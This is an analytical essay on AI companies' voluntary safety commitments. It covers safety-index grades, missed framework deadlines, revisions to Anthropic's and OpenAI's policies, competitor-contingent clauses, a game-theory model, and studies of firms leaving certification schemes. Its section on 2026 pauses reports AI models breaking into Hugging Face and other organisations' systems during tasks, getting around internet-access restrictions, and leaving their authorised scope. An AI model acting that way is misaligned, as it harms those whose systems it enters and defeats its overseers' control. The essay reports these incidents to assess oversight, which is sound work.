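The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected public documents and news reports, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator counted. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

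| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Grade | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not included |

The top mark on this scale is 4.3. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The letter grades make some of the differences look larger than they are. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02, although the report's text gives its grade as a C+. xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

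The results are also not fully comparable with winter's. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on serious incidents and military use. Both belong to the area called "current harms", where xAI received an F after reports that people had used its Grok model to produce nude images of others, including minors. The panel also gained a member, and for the first time xAI did not return the survey. Some of xAI's fall may therefore come from the new indicators and its missing answers. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how closely the experts agreed about a company.

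Unlike the White House study, the index mostly grades companies against the experts' idea of good practice, so a company could keep every promise it has made and still fail. On "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that might match or exceed human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+, and six companies got an F.

Mistral objected to being ranked last. According to an AFP report carried by NDTV, the company said the index's framework did not suit how it develops AI. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey.

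Mistral's objection is reasonable for some indicators. For example, one measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to prevent once customers have their own copy. But Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy whatever kind of model it builds. It promised in Seoul to publish a framework, but the institute found none.

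The institute's own views are another reason for caution. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be made safe, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company may have sensible reasons to decline either. Some of the experts are also outspoken critics of the industry. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, David Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A panel less worried about extreme risks might have graded more generously, though that doesn't make these grades wrong.

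The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. It says it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. It adds that hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture may get too little weight, and that its benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the real harm.

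The results also go out of date quickly. The panel graded Anthropic mainly on Claude Opus 4.7, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 by the time the index appeared in July.

### Missed deadlines after Seoul

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next major summit, held in Paris in February 2025. That deadline makes the promise unusually easy to check. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later.

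In early 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, showed eleven companies with a published framework, though xAI's was only a draft. The count later reached twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework, including all three from China. By June 2026, Mistral and Z.ai, one of the Chinese signatories, still had not published theirs, more than a year after the deadline.

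The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reached a harsher verdict a week after the deadline. It found that most of the original sixteen companies had not fully kept their promise, and it named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral. Meta and xAI both appear on METR's list of companies with frameworks because METR counted published documents, whereas the Midas Project checked whether those documents contained everything the companies had promised.

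Companies have also published some models' safety reports late and others not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. That defence is weak when anyone can already use the model, because people who want to know its risks need the report at the start. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying the model didn't need one because it was not at the frontier.

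OpenAI's answer depends on what it had promised. The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covers models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and lists GPT-4 among the models then at that frontier. The text leaves unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or changes as new models appear. If it refers to July 2023, the pledge covers any model stronger than GPT-4 and its rivals at the time. If the frontier moves, a company can release a model slightly weaker than the best one available without having to report on it.

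Meta gave a more useful reply when Transformer asked why the company did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, a risk the White House pledge names. Meta confirmed that it ran no specific test for this, but said it did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. That testing doesn't fulfil the promise as written, but the reply gives outsiders something they can evaluate, and a tracker should print it next to the score of 0.

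### What a low score can mean

A company may get a low score because it did not take a safety step, took it without telling anyone, or never promised to take it. These cases call for different responses from a buyer or scheme operator, but a single percentage does not distinguish them.

Scores for the security of model weights can depend on disclosure as well as on protection. Wang and colleagues gave undocumented security a 0, so an average score of 23% could mean that every company protects its weights as promised and 23% of them publish proof, or that only 23% protect them and all of those publish proof. The Future of Life Institute left weight security out of its index because companies rarely disclose it. This is fairer to companies with good reasons for secrecy, but it removes any pressure to disclose more. A company could let an outside auditor confirm that it has a programme against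 insider theft without revealing how the programme works.

A tracker that reports only the share of promises kept rewards companies for promising little. Suppose one company promises to test every model before release and tests nine out of ten, while another promises to test "where appropriate" and tests two out of ten. The first has broken its promise and the second arguably has not, although the first is far more careful. Similarly, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud can't break the Seoul commitments because they never signed them, but that is little reason to trust them more than a signatory that published its framework late.

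Trackers could avoid much of this confusion by recording one of four results instead of a 1 or a 0:

| Result | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Dated evidence meets the criterion | Adobe's bug bounty covers Firefly |
| Broken | Evidence shows that the company did not do what it promised | Mistral had published no safety framework by June 2026 |
| No evidence | The company may have kept the promise privately | Many companies' security for model weights |
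| Not covered | The promise does not apply to this company or product | Anthropic and the marking of AI-generated images |

If a company promised to publish something, the lack of a document is enough to call the promise broken. The last category should stay out of the average, so that no company gets points it didn't earn. Trackers should also rate how demanding each promise is, separately from whether the company kept it.

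The archive from the first step matters when a company rewrites a promise. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. These companies might appear to have kept their word if they are scored only against the latest text. A tracker that saved the earlier versions can score them against both the old and new text.

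## Responding when a requirement becomes inconvenient

A company can promise safeguards for future models before it has to pay for them. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when, as Anthropic (2026) recalled, language models were essentially chat interfaces. The safeguards it promised became expensive only as its models approached the capabilities named in the policy. At that point, a company can pay for the safeguards or look for a way around the requirement, and some workarounds are hard for outsiders to see.

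### Six options, from least to most visible

1. Comply and bear the cost. Outsiders rarely learn of this unless the company tells them. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its "ASL-3" safeguards, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which include software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It credits its policy with pushing it to build them.

2. Reinterpret the requirement. The text stays the same, so comparing versions reveals nothing. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of the text required an update.

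3. Delay. Outsiders can notice this if the deadline is public, as it was for the frameworks promised in Seoul. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of internal evaluations three days late, and outsiders know about it because Anthropic said so.

4. Make the requirement conditional on rivals. A *competitor-contingent clause* lets a company relax a safeguard if rivals do not apply a similar one. Adding the clause changes nothing that day, and it can sit in a footnote for years.

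5. Amend the text. Anyone who saved the old version can see the difference.

6. Leave the scheme. If the operator publishes a list of participants, the company's name disappears from it.

Saved copies of a document will not reveal reinterpretations or unannounced delays, but a company's own staff may notice them, so internal reporting channels can help bring them to light. Anthropic lets employees anonymously report suspected breaches of its policy, and it published an expanded version of that procedure in March 2026.

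### A test for dilution

Some requirements deserve to go, because the technology has changed or because they never worked. Four questions help to separate a justified update from a dilution:

1. Did the company announce the change before it needed it? A company that relaxes a rule just as the rule starts to apply has an obvious motive.
2. Did it give evidence that outsiders can examine, as well as reasons?
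3. Did it put something of equal strength in place? A replacement is equally strong if it would stop the same conduct in the same circumstances. Publishing a report on a danger is useful, but it does not replace a duty to stop.
4. Who approved it, and could they have refused?

Two small changes by Anthropic show how the test works. After the late evaluations of 2024, it doubled the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. This was probably a justified update, though the timing looks bad. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had made its teams rush. It also kept a separate trigger that requires a new evaluation whenever a model's effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms) has grown fourfold, so a big jump in capability would still lead to an evaluation.

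The second change took effect on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It first applied ASL-3 to a model that same month. Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic published no evidence with it and did not replace the lost protection, so the change was a minor dilution by this test.

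When a company changes a requirement, the timing of the change and what replaces the requirement should count for most, because a company can always write down reasons. Approval counts for less when everyone who approves the change belongs to the company.

### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

The much larger change came on 24 February 2026. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026) no longer includes that promise.

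| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready | Interim measures of equal assurance; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause the training of equally capable ones | Keep ASL-3 protections in place; no general duty to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required, at a minimum, once a model dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
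| First threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Rivals without similar safeguards | A footnote let Anthropic lower its own | Anthropic adopts the strongest safeguards only if it has a clear lead or rivals have them too |
| Public reporting | Summaries of evaluations and safeguards with each release | A report on overall risk every three to six months, plus a roadmap of safety goals |

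Anthropic gave up its promise to add stronger safeguards, and to stop if they were late, but it did not weaken any safeguard it already had.

The older promise was also less firm than most readers thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the governance institute GovAI, traces its escape clause through the versions. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any developer that posed a serious risk to the world because it had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic describes the old commitments as applying whatever other developers did, without mentioning the exception in its own footnote.

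Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting position. It used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had none. Now it begins with weaker ones and raises them if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

On the question of timing, Anthropic says it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where the old version would have been hardest to follow. But on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it had said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the first threshold for automated AI research, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Crossing the old threshold would not have forced a pause by itself, however. Anthropic would have had to show in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals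 of its own, and it had already published a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6.

The evidence is mixed. Anthropic makes a good case that its thresholds were too vague to settle whether a model had crossed them. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk is high either. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Its evidence that it could not have met the higher requirements alone is weaker. It cites a RAND report which found that "SL5", security against the most capable state attackers, is currently impossible. The security standard it moved into the industry recommendations is roughly SL4, one level lower. (The old policy did warn that the most advanced models might need more than that.)

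The replacements improve disclosure, but unlike the requirement they replaced, neither document makes Anthropic stop. Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Reports why it went ahead. If its argument depends on what rivals are doing, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must both approve the report. Anthropic calls the goals in its roadmap public goals rather than hard commitments.

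Anthropic's board approved the rewrite in consultation with the trust, as the old version required. The trust could advise on the change but not veto it. The new version took effect on the day Anthropic published it, so the public had no chance to comment beforehand.

By this test, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy weakened the commitment to stop, though Anthropic announced the change openly and explained it at length. Anthropic also considered defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, which would have been far harder for outsiders to notice, but rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

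Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026, and not all of the changes strengthened it. In April it strengthened the policy by giving the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before.

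Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated research twice. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools are greatly speeding up research but overall progress is still steady or slowing. Anthropic reasons that the trend might simply continue in this case. Mandatory outside review and Anthropic's two promises to delay a model for safety reasons apply only to models past this threshold, so redefining it can change which models those commitments cover.

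### OpenAI's 2025 framework and the Critical threshold

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, and now it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old score measured the risk that remained after safeguards. Two other changes in the revision mattered more.

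The first change was that OpenAI stopped evaluating how persuasive its models are. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached medium risk for persuasion, so under the old rules a rating one level higher would have blocked a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that persuasion falls outside the company's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company would instead handle persuasion through its usage rules and by monitoring misuse. Those measures can catch an abusive customer, but no degree of persuasive ability would now block a model's release. OpenAI therefore does badly on both the timing of this change and the measures that replaced the evaluation.

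In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to how the framework defines the dangers it covers. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, so a serious danger that nobody can measure does not count. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the clearer structure and the new attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, the critic concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

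The other important change was a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework kept a rule that if a model reached the "Critical" level in a category such as cybersecurity, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework. By then, internal tests already suggested that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*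 that the model had reached that level, and still referred readers to the April 2025 framework.

The expected update came late. The changes OpenAI described in August were mostly stricter, including more monitoring and earlier security checks, so the delay alone does not mean the rewrite weakened the requirements. Comparing the finished text with the 2025 version, especially the clause on halting development, would help show whether it did.

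### Google DeepMind, Meta and the spread of conditional clauses

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or take other protective steps, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic made much the same distinction between its own plans and industry recommendations a year later.

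Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, may produce a similar result without a comparable clause. In it, Meta committed to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if Meta could not reduce the risk. Once a rival's model can enable the same attack, Meta's model arguably no longer meets that condition.

| Clause | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
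| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind may not follow its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, but must stay above the rival's level |
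| Anthropic, February 2026 | No rival is close behind, or all close rivals can show that risk is contained | Anthropic delays its own model until it meets a similar standard |

Three of these clauses appeared within about six months, though that does not prove that one company copied another. The companies do read each other's work. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that its safety reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria.

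### Does it help if one company stops alone?

The companies mainly defend these clauses by arguing that a pause by only one company makes nobody safer. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The total risk depends on every developer, and a pause by one leaves the others' models just as dangerous.

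Another of Anthropic's reasons was that a company has a motive to deny crossing a threshold if crossing it triggers a ruinously expensive safeguard. Without that consequence, the company can be more honest about how dangerous its models are. Williams and Freund find this fairly persuasive. As they see it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last option. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, but they became more favourable as they studied it.

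They still list several objections. A company that stops selling its best model sends a very believable signal that it considers the danger serious, and that might move governments or rivals to act. A report that admits the danger but defends the release will not get the same reaction. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning for it harder than it does. It could also have kept some easier promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or the board's approval before it releases a very capable model.

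Their most worrying objection is that other companies may use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the reports. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first version, and presents this as a success of its "race to the top". If rivals copy stricter policies that quickly, they can probably copy looser ones too.

OpenAI recognises the danger of a race to the bottom, so it promises to keep its safeguards above its rival's level. But the least careful developer still determines how low those safeguards can go. If another company released a powerful model with no safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own to slightly more than none, provided it judged that this added little to the overall risk. That judgement gets easier as the number of dangerous models grows, because if ten companies each released one, each could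 truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

### A game with two companies

A simple game shows why a promise that both companies want can still fail. Companies A and B have agreed to a safety rule, and each must decide whether to follow it. The numbers are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, including profit and safety. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
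|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drops the rule** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops the rule, A gets 1 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping the rule whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. Both drop it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

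Now suppose a company loses 2 if it drops the rule, perhaps because customers leave. If its rival keeps the rule, dropping it is now worth 2, less than the 3 for keeping it. If its rival drops the rule, dropping it is worth −1, less than the 0 for keeping it. Each company now does better by keeping the rule whatever the other does. With these payoffs, any penalty above 1 is enough to do this.

The companies' argument about pausing alone depends on the table's payoff of 0 for a company that keeps the rule alone. Suppose that company instead gets 2, because its example moves a government to act or because it values having done no harm. A would then prefer to keep the rule if B dropped it, since 2 is more than 1. A would still prefer to drop the rule if B kept it, since 4 is more than 3, but the two companies would no longer both end up without a rule. Anthropic and its critics disagree mainly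 about this payoff, which nobody has measured.

A competitor-contingent clause is meant to change the companies' incentives without an outside penalty. Each company announces that it will keep the rule as long as the other does. If B could see a breach at once and drop the rule too, A would get 1 for cheating instead of 4, so it would keep the rule.

In practice the discovery takes time. Suppose the companies compete for a year, payoffs build up evenly, and B discovers A's breach after a share *t* of the year. A gets 4 at the yearly rate until then and 1 afterwards, which makes:

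4*t* + 1(1 − *t*) = 1 + 3*t*

A gains by cheating if the breach earns it more than 3. This happens when *t* is more than two thirds, meaning that B takes more than eight months to discover the breach. A breach that B discovers after three months earns A only 1.75, and one that B discovers after ten months earns it 3.5.

If the competition has no end date, whether a company keeps the rule depends on *δ*, as in the honesty model for assessors. Suppose both companies abandon the rule for good once a breach is discovered. A company does not benefit from a breach that stays hidden for *n* periods as long as *δⁿ* is at least one third. A patient company with a *δ* of 0.9 therefore keeps the rule even if a breach would stay hidden for ten periods, while a company with a *δ* of 0.5 keeps it only if its rival would find out after one period.

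These figures assume that the advantage builds up gradually. If most of it comes at launch, because the first company to release a product wins customers who then stay, B has to discover the breach before launch. This is a serious difficulty for AI because outsiders can test a released model but can rarely see how a company guards its model weights or uses a model internally. A conditional clause therefore suits rules about released products better than rules about security or training.

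### What a workable clause would need

The game also shows a conflict in OpenAI's clause. OpenAI has to confirm a rival's breach rigorously before it responds, which is sensible because a false alarm could end a rule that both sides were keeping. If there is a 20% chance that one company wrongly accuses the other and both then drop the rule, the expected payoff for each falls from 3 to 2.6. But the longer confirmation takes, the more a rival gains from a real breach.

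Anthropic's current clause has a different weakness. It says Anthropic will match its rivals' safeguards once it has strong evidence that all close rivals can show risk is contained. If every developer adopted that wording, each would wait for the others to go first. Anthropic's promise to be careful when it has a clear lead helps only if someone is clearly ahead. The promise also ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and a delay uses up that lead.

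A scheme operator may have to accept a clause that lets participants relax a safeguard if a rival lacks it, but it can reduce the problems this causes. It should have participants start with the safeguard in place and list in advance the events that would release them from it. An outside body that already sees confidential information from several participants could confirm a breach faster than a competitor can. Any relaxation should end after a short period, say 90 days, unless someone shows that the rival still lacks the safeguard. The operator should also name some minimum safeguards that participants must keep whatever their rivals do.

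For ordinary amendments, a notice period would help most. Participants could tighten a rule immediately but would have to announce any loosening 60 days before it takes effect. Outsiders would then have time to object, and a company could not remove a threshold a few days before crossing it.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted some burdens their rivals did not share, although the game predicts that companies will avoid such burdens.

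In July an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. On 7 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, by 18 August OpenAI had also put a two-week pause on training intended to prepare models for deployment and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward).

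Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, in Business Today, quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying work would stay on hold for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. But two weeks is only about a quarter of the usual gap between OpenAI's recent model releases, so the known burden was small compared with that of an open-ended pause.

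Two more decisions followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused other training and tool use by its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. At the end of August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during evaluations, Anthropic said it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

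Of these responses, the pause in Astra work is the most likely to have been caused by a written commitment. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it paused work when its tests suggested that Astra might have reached that level. But the break-in at Hugging Face had happened less than a month earlier, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the framework alone would have led to the pause.

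The incidents are the more likely cause of the wider training pauses. The 2025 framework had no rule that would have stopped deployment training in general. OpenAI says its new measures are not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach and reflect higher standards for more capable models. But it acknowledged, according to Business Today, that the breach showed its earlier safety assumptions were too weak. The September pause followed directly from another incident.

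The GPT-6.1 decision seems to have come from a failed test. OpenAI's framework lists reliably following instructions as one possible reason to trust a powerful model, so the decision fits the framework, but the press accounts do not say that the framework required it. Anthropic's pause is hard to attribute to a written promise, since the company had removed its general duty to pause six months earlier. Its policy said only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its remaining commitments did not cover.

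Outside pressure probably contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Both companies faced growing scrutiny after the incidents, and a company that expects hostile questions from customers and politicians has a commercial reason to slow down. Neither is known to have cited a less careful rival as a reason to continue. This is weak evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the game, since the pauses were so short that neither company had much to gain from that argument.

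The written documents may have mattered less directly. OpenAI had a definition of Critical cyber capability, and tests for it, because it had written a framework. Without that definition and those tests, its staff might have argued for weeks about whether Astra was dangerous enough to justify stopping.

Anthropic's adoption of ASL-3 in May 2025 is better evidence that a written promise can change what a company does. Anthropic added safeguards because its policy required them when a model came near a certain threshold, even though it could not establish that its model had crossed that threshold and no comparable incident had forced it to act. It also describes the cost as reasonable. Anthropic could keep this promise without other companies doing the same, and nine months later it withdrew the promises it did not expect to be able to keep on its own.

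## Handling withdrawal and the end of a scheme

Customers are usually better off when a company leaves a scheme than when it stays and ignores the requirements, provided they hear that it has left. Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent in January because it has an AIUC-1 certificate, and the vendor lets the certificate expire in March. The vendor has no commercial reason to tell the hospital, which may go on relying on the certificate for years. Customers do not have this problem with a company that never joined, such as Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

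### What an orderly exit needs

A scheme needs rules for companies that choose to leave just as much as for those whose certifier withdraws the certificate. It should put the rules for leaving in the contract that each participant signs on joining, because a departing company has little reason to agree to anything new.

1. The participant gives notice, say 90 days, and the requirements apply until the last day. Otherwise it could leave on the morning it releases a model that would have failed the tests. If a company has not arranged its renewal 90 days before the certificate expires, the operator can mark the entry "renewal not confirmed".

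2. The participant publishes its reason. Most companies will pick a flattering one, so the operator should add the facts it holds, such as the result of the latest test and any faults the company had not yet fixed.

3. The participant removes the mark from its website, contracts and sales material by a fixed date. It may still mention that it used to be certified if it gives both the start and the end date.

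4. The operator keeps the company in the register and adds the end date and the reason. The website of SA8000, a standard for working conditions, lists both certified and decertified organisations. Podrecca, Orzes and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of abandoning social responsibility certifications*, used these lists to find out which companies leave and how they fare afterwards.

5. The contract settles what happens to products already sold. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, it can replace the model at any time, so the certificate should end for every customer on the same day. A model that customers have downloaded stays as the assessor tested it. Its entry can remain, with a note that nobody has checked it since.

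6. A company that wants to return takes the same full assessment as a newcomer, and its new certificate shows the gap.

A pledge has no certifier to enforce any of this. But the government that collected the pledge could keep a dated list of signatories and ask each one every year whether it still considers itself bound.

### Why firms give up ISO 9001

AI certification is too new to have a useful record of departures, so the evidence comes from older standards. About a million companies hold a certificate for ISO 9001, the quality management standard. Around 60,000 lose it each year, or 18% of those due for renewal, though this estimate uses 2015 data.

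*A survey on ISO 9001 decertified companies* (Delfino, Peixinho and colleagues, 2023) asked Portuguese firms why they were no longer certified. The researchers drew 83 names at random from the 237 firms that lost their certificates in 2015, found 58 that qualified for the survey and received 27 usable replies. Firms could give several reasons. Sixteen said that certification cost too much for what it brought, ten blamed Portugal's economic crisis, and eight had failed to meet the requirements. Another eight said that the certificate had expired, which doesn't explain why they hadn't renewed it.

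The eight firms that fell short of the requirements show why a departing company should not be the only one to explain its exit. Nine of the 27 firms also reported that their staff had not followed documented procedures while the firms were certified, which is symbol-substance decoupling.

Delfino and colleagues conclude that the trouble starts before certification, when a firm wants the certificate more for external reasons, such as its image or market share, than to improve its own work. Their evidence for this is limited. Better internal organisation tied with image and market share as the most common motive, at nine firms each. The statistical test failed to reject the claim that most of the firms had external motives, but that does not confirm it. The study also included no firms that had stayed certified, and those may have had the same motives.

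*Factors influencing firm propensity for ISO 9001 withdrawal* (Ferreira and Cândido, 2021), a larger survey, points to a slightly different explanation. It covered 221 Portuguese firms that were still certified. The main predictors of a firm's inclination to withdraw included difficulty in getting certified, a lack of external benefits, and how well the firm expected to do without the certificate. The survey measured inclination, and some firms inclined to withdraw will have stayed. But the results suggest that a firm that joins to win customers is at risk of withdrawing mainly if it does not win them.

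Other studies give different reasons for withdrawal. A study of Italian manufacturers found that customers had stopped asking for the certificate, while one in Slovenia attributed withdrawals to poor implementation. An operator shouldn't assume that either reason applies to its own leavers, and publishing the reason for each exit would give it better evidence.

### What happened to firms that left

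Three Portuguese studies used company accounts instead of opinions. Their method, an *event study*, compares each firm's results after an event with the results expected without it. The researchers match the firm with others of similar size and profitability, and assume that without the event its results would have changed by as much as theirs. Suppose a firm earned a 5% return on its assets before it lost its certificate, and the typical return of its matched firms then rose from 4% to 4.5%. The firm's expected return is 5.5%, so if it actually earns 5.2%, its *abnormal performance* is −0.3 percentage points.

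In *The Financial Impact of a Withdrawn ISO 9001 Certificate*, Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho (2016) compared 143 firms that had lost their certificates with matched firms and found no significant difference in return on assets, return on sales or sales growth.

In *Why firms lose their ISO 9001 certification* (2021), the same researchers, Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho, tested whether disappointing results had driven firms out. They followed 278 small and medium-sized firms that gained their first certificate in 2008, 23 of which had lost it by 2011. While certified, those 23 had done about as well as comparable firms, so poor performance did not explain their departure. With so few leavers, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

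In Portugal's accreditation database, only about 17% of the firms that lose ISO 9001 certification later regain it. Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho (2026), in *Recovering a lost ISO 9001 certification*, studied 101 firms that regained it after a one-year gap and then stayed certified for three years. They found that regaining it made no significant difference to the firms' profitability or sales growth.

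The figures vary so much from firm to firm that "no significant difference" does not rule out a large one. In one comparison, the returning firms' sales growth averaged 13.5 percentage points below expectation, but this was not statistically significant. The median shortfall was only 2.6 points, so a few extreme firms produced most of the average.

A more serious limit is that an event study needs accounts from after the event, and closed firms don't file any, so the finding of no harm applies only to firms that survived after leaving. The Slovenian study followed 291 organisations that lost their certificates between 2009 and 2012, and up to 45% of them closed within four years. Many were already in trouble before they left, which may be why they lost their certificates. This still matters to a buyer, because a supplier that drops its certificate to save money may be close to failing.

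None of the three Portuguese studies measured whether the firms' products got worse. Some firms that leave keep all or part of their quality system running without the certificate, as Polish researchers found in seven case studies, and others had never followed the system closely. In either case, losing the certificate would not change the firm's accounts. These results are a concern for any operator that relies on the fear of losing a certificate to make participants comply, because most of the Portuguese firms seem to have had little to fear.

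### Leaving a stricter labour standard

SA8000 sets rules on forced labour, working hours, pay, discrimination and safety at work. Leaving it has become more common. About 280 of 3,000 participants (9%) left in 2010, compared with 650 of 5,000 (13%) in 2019.

Podrecca and colleagues studied all 136 publicly listed companies they could identify that had adopted the standard by 2013 and later left it. They matched these companies with others that had never adopted the standard, and also compared them with 94 listed companies that were still certified. They then interviewed managers at ten of the companies that had left.

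Sales and profitability rose at first after these companies joined. Three to five years later they earned less operating income per employee than the matched companies, and after five years their profitability was lower too. When they left, their sales didn't change. Their operating income per employee and profitability improved, although the gain in profitability was significant only in the first year.

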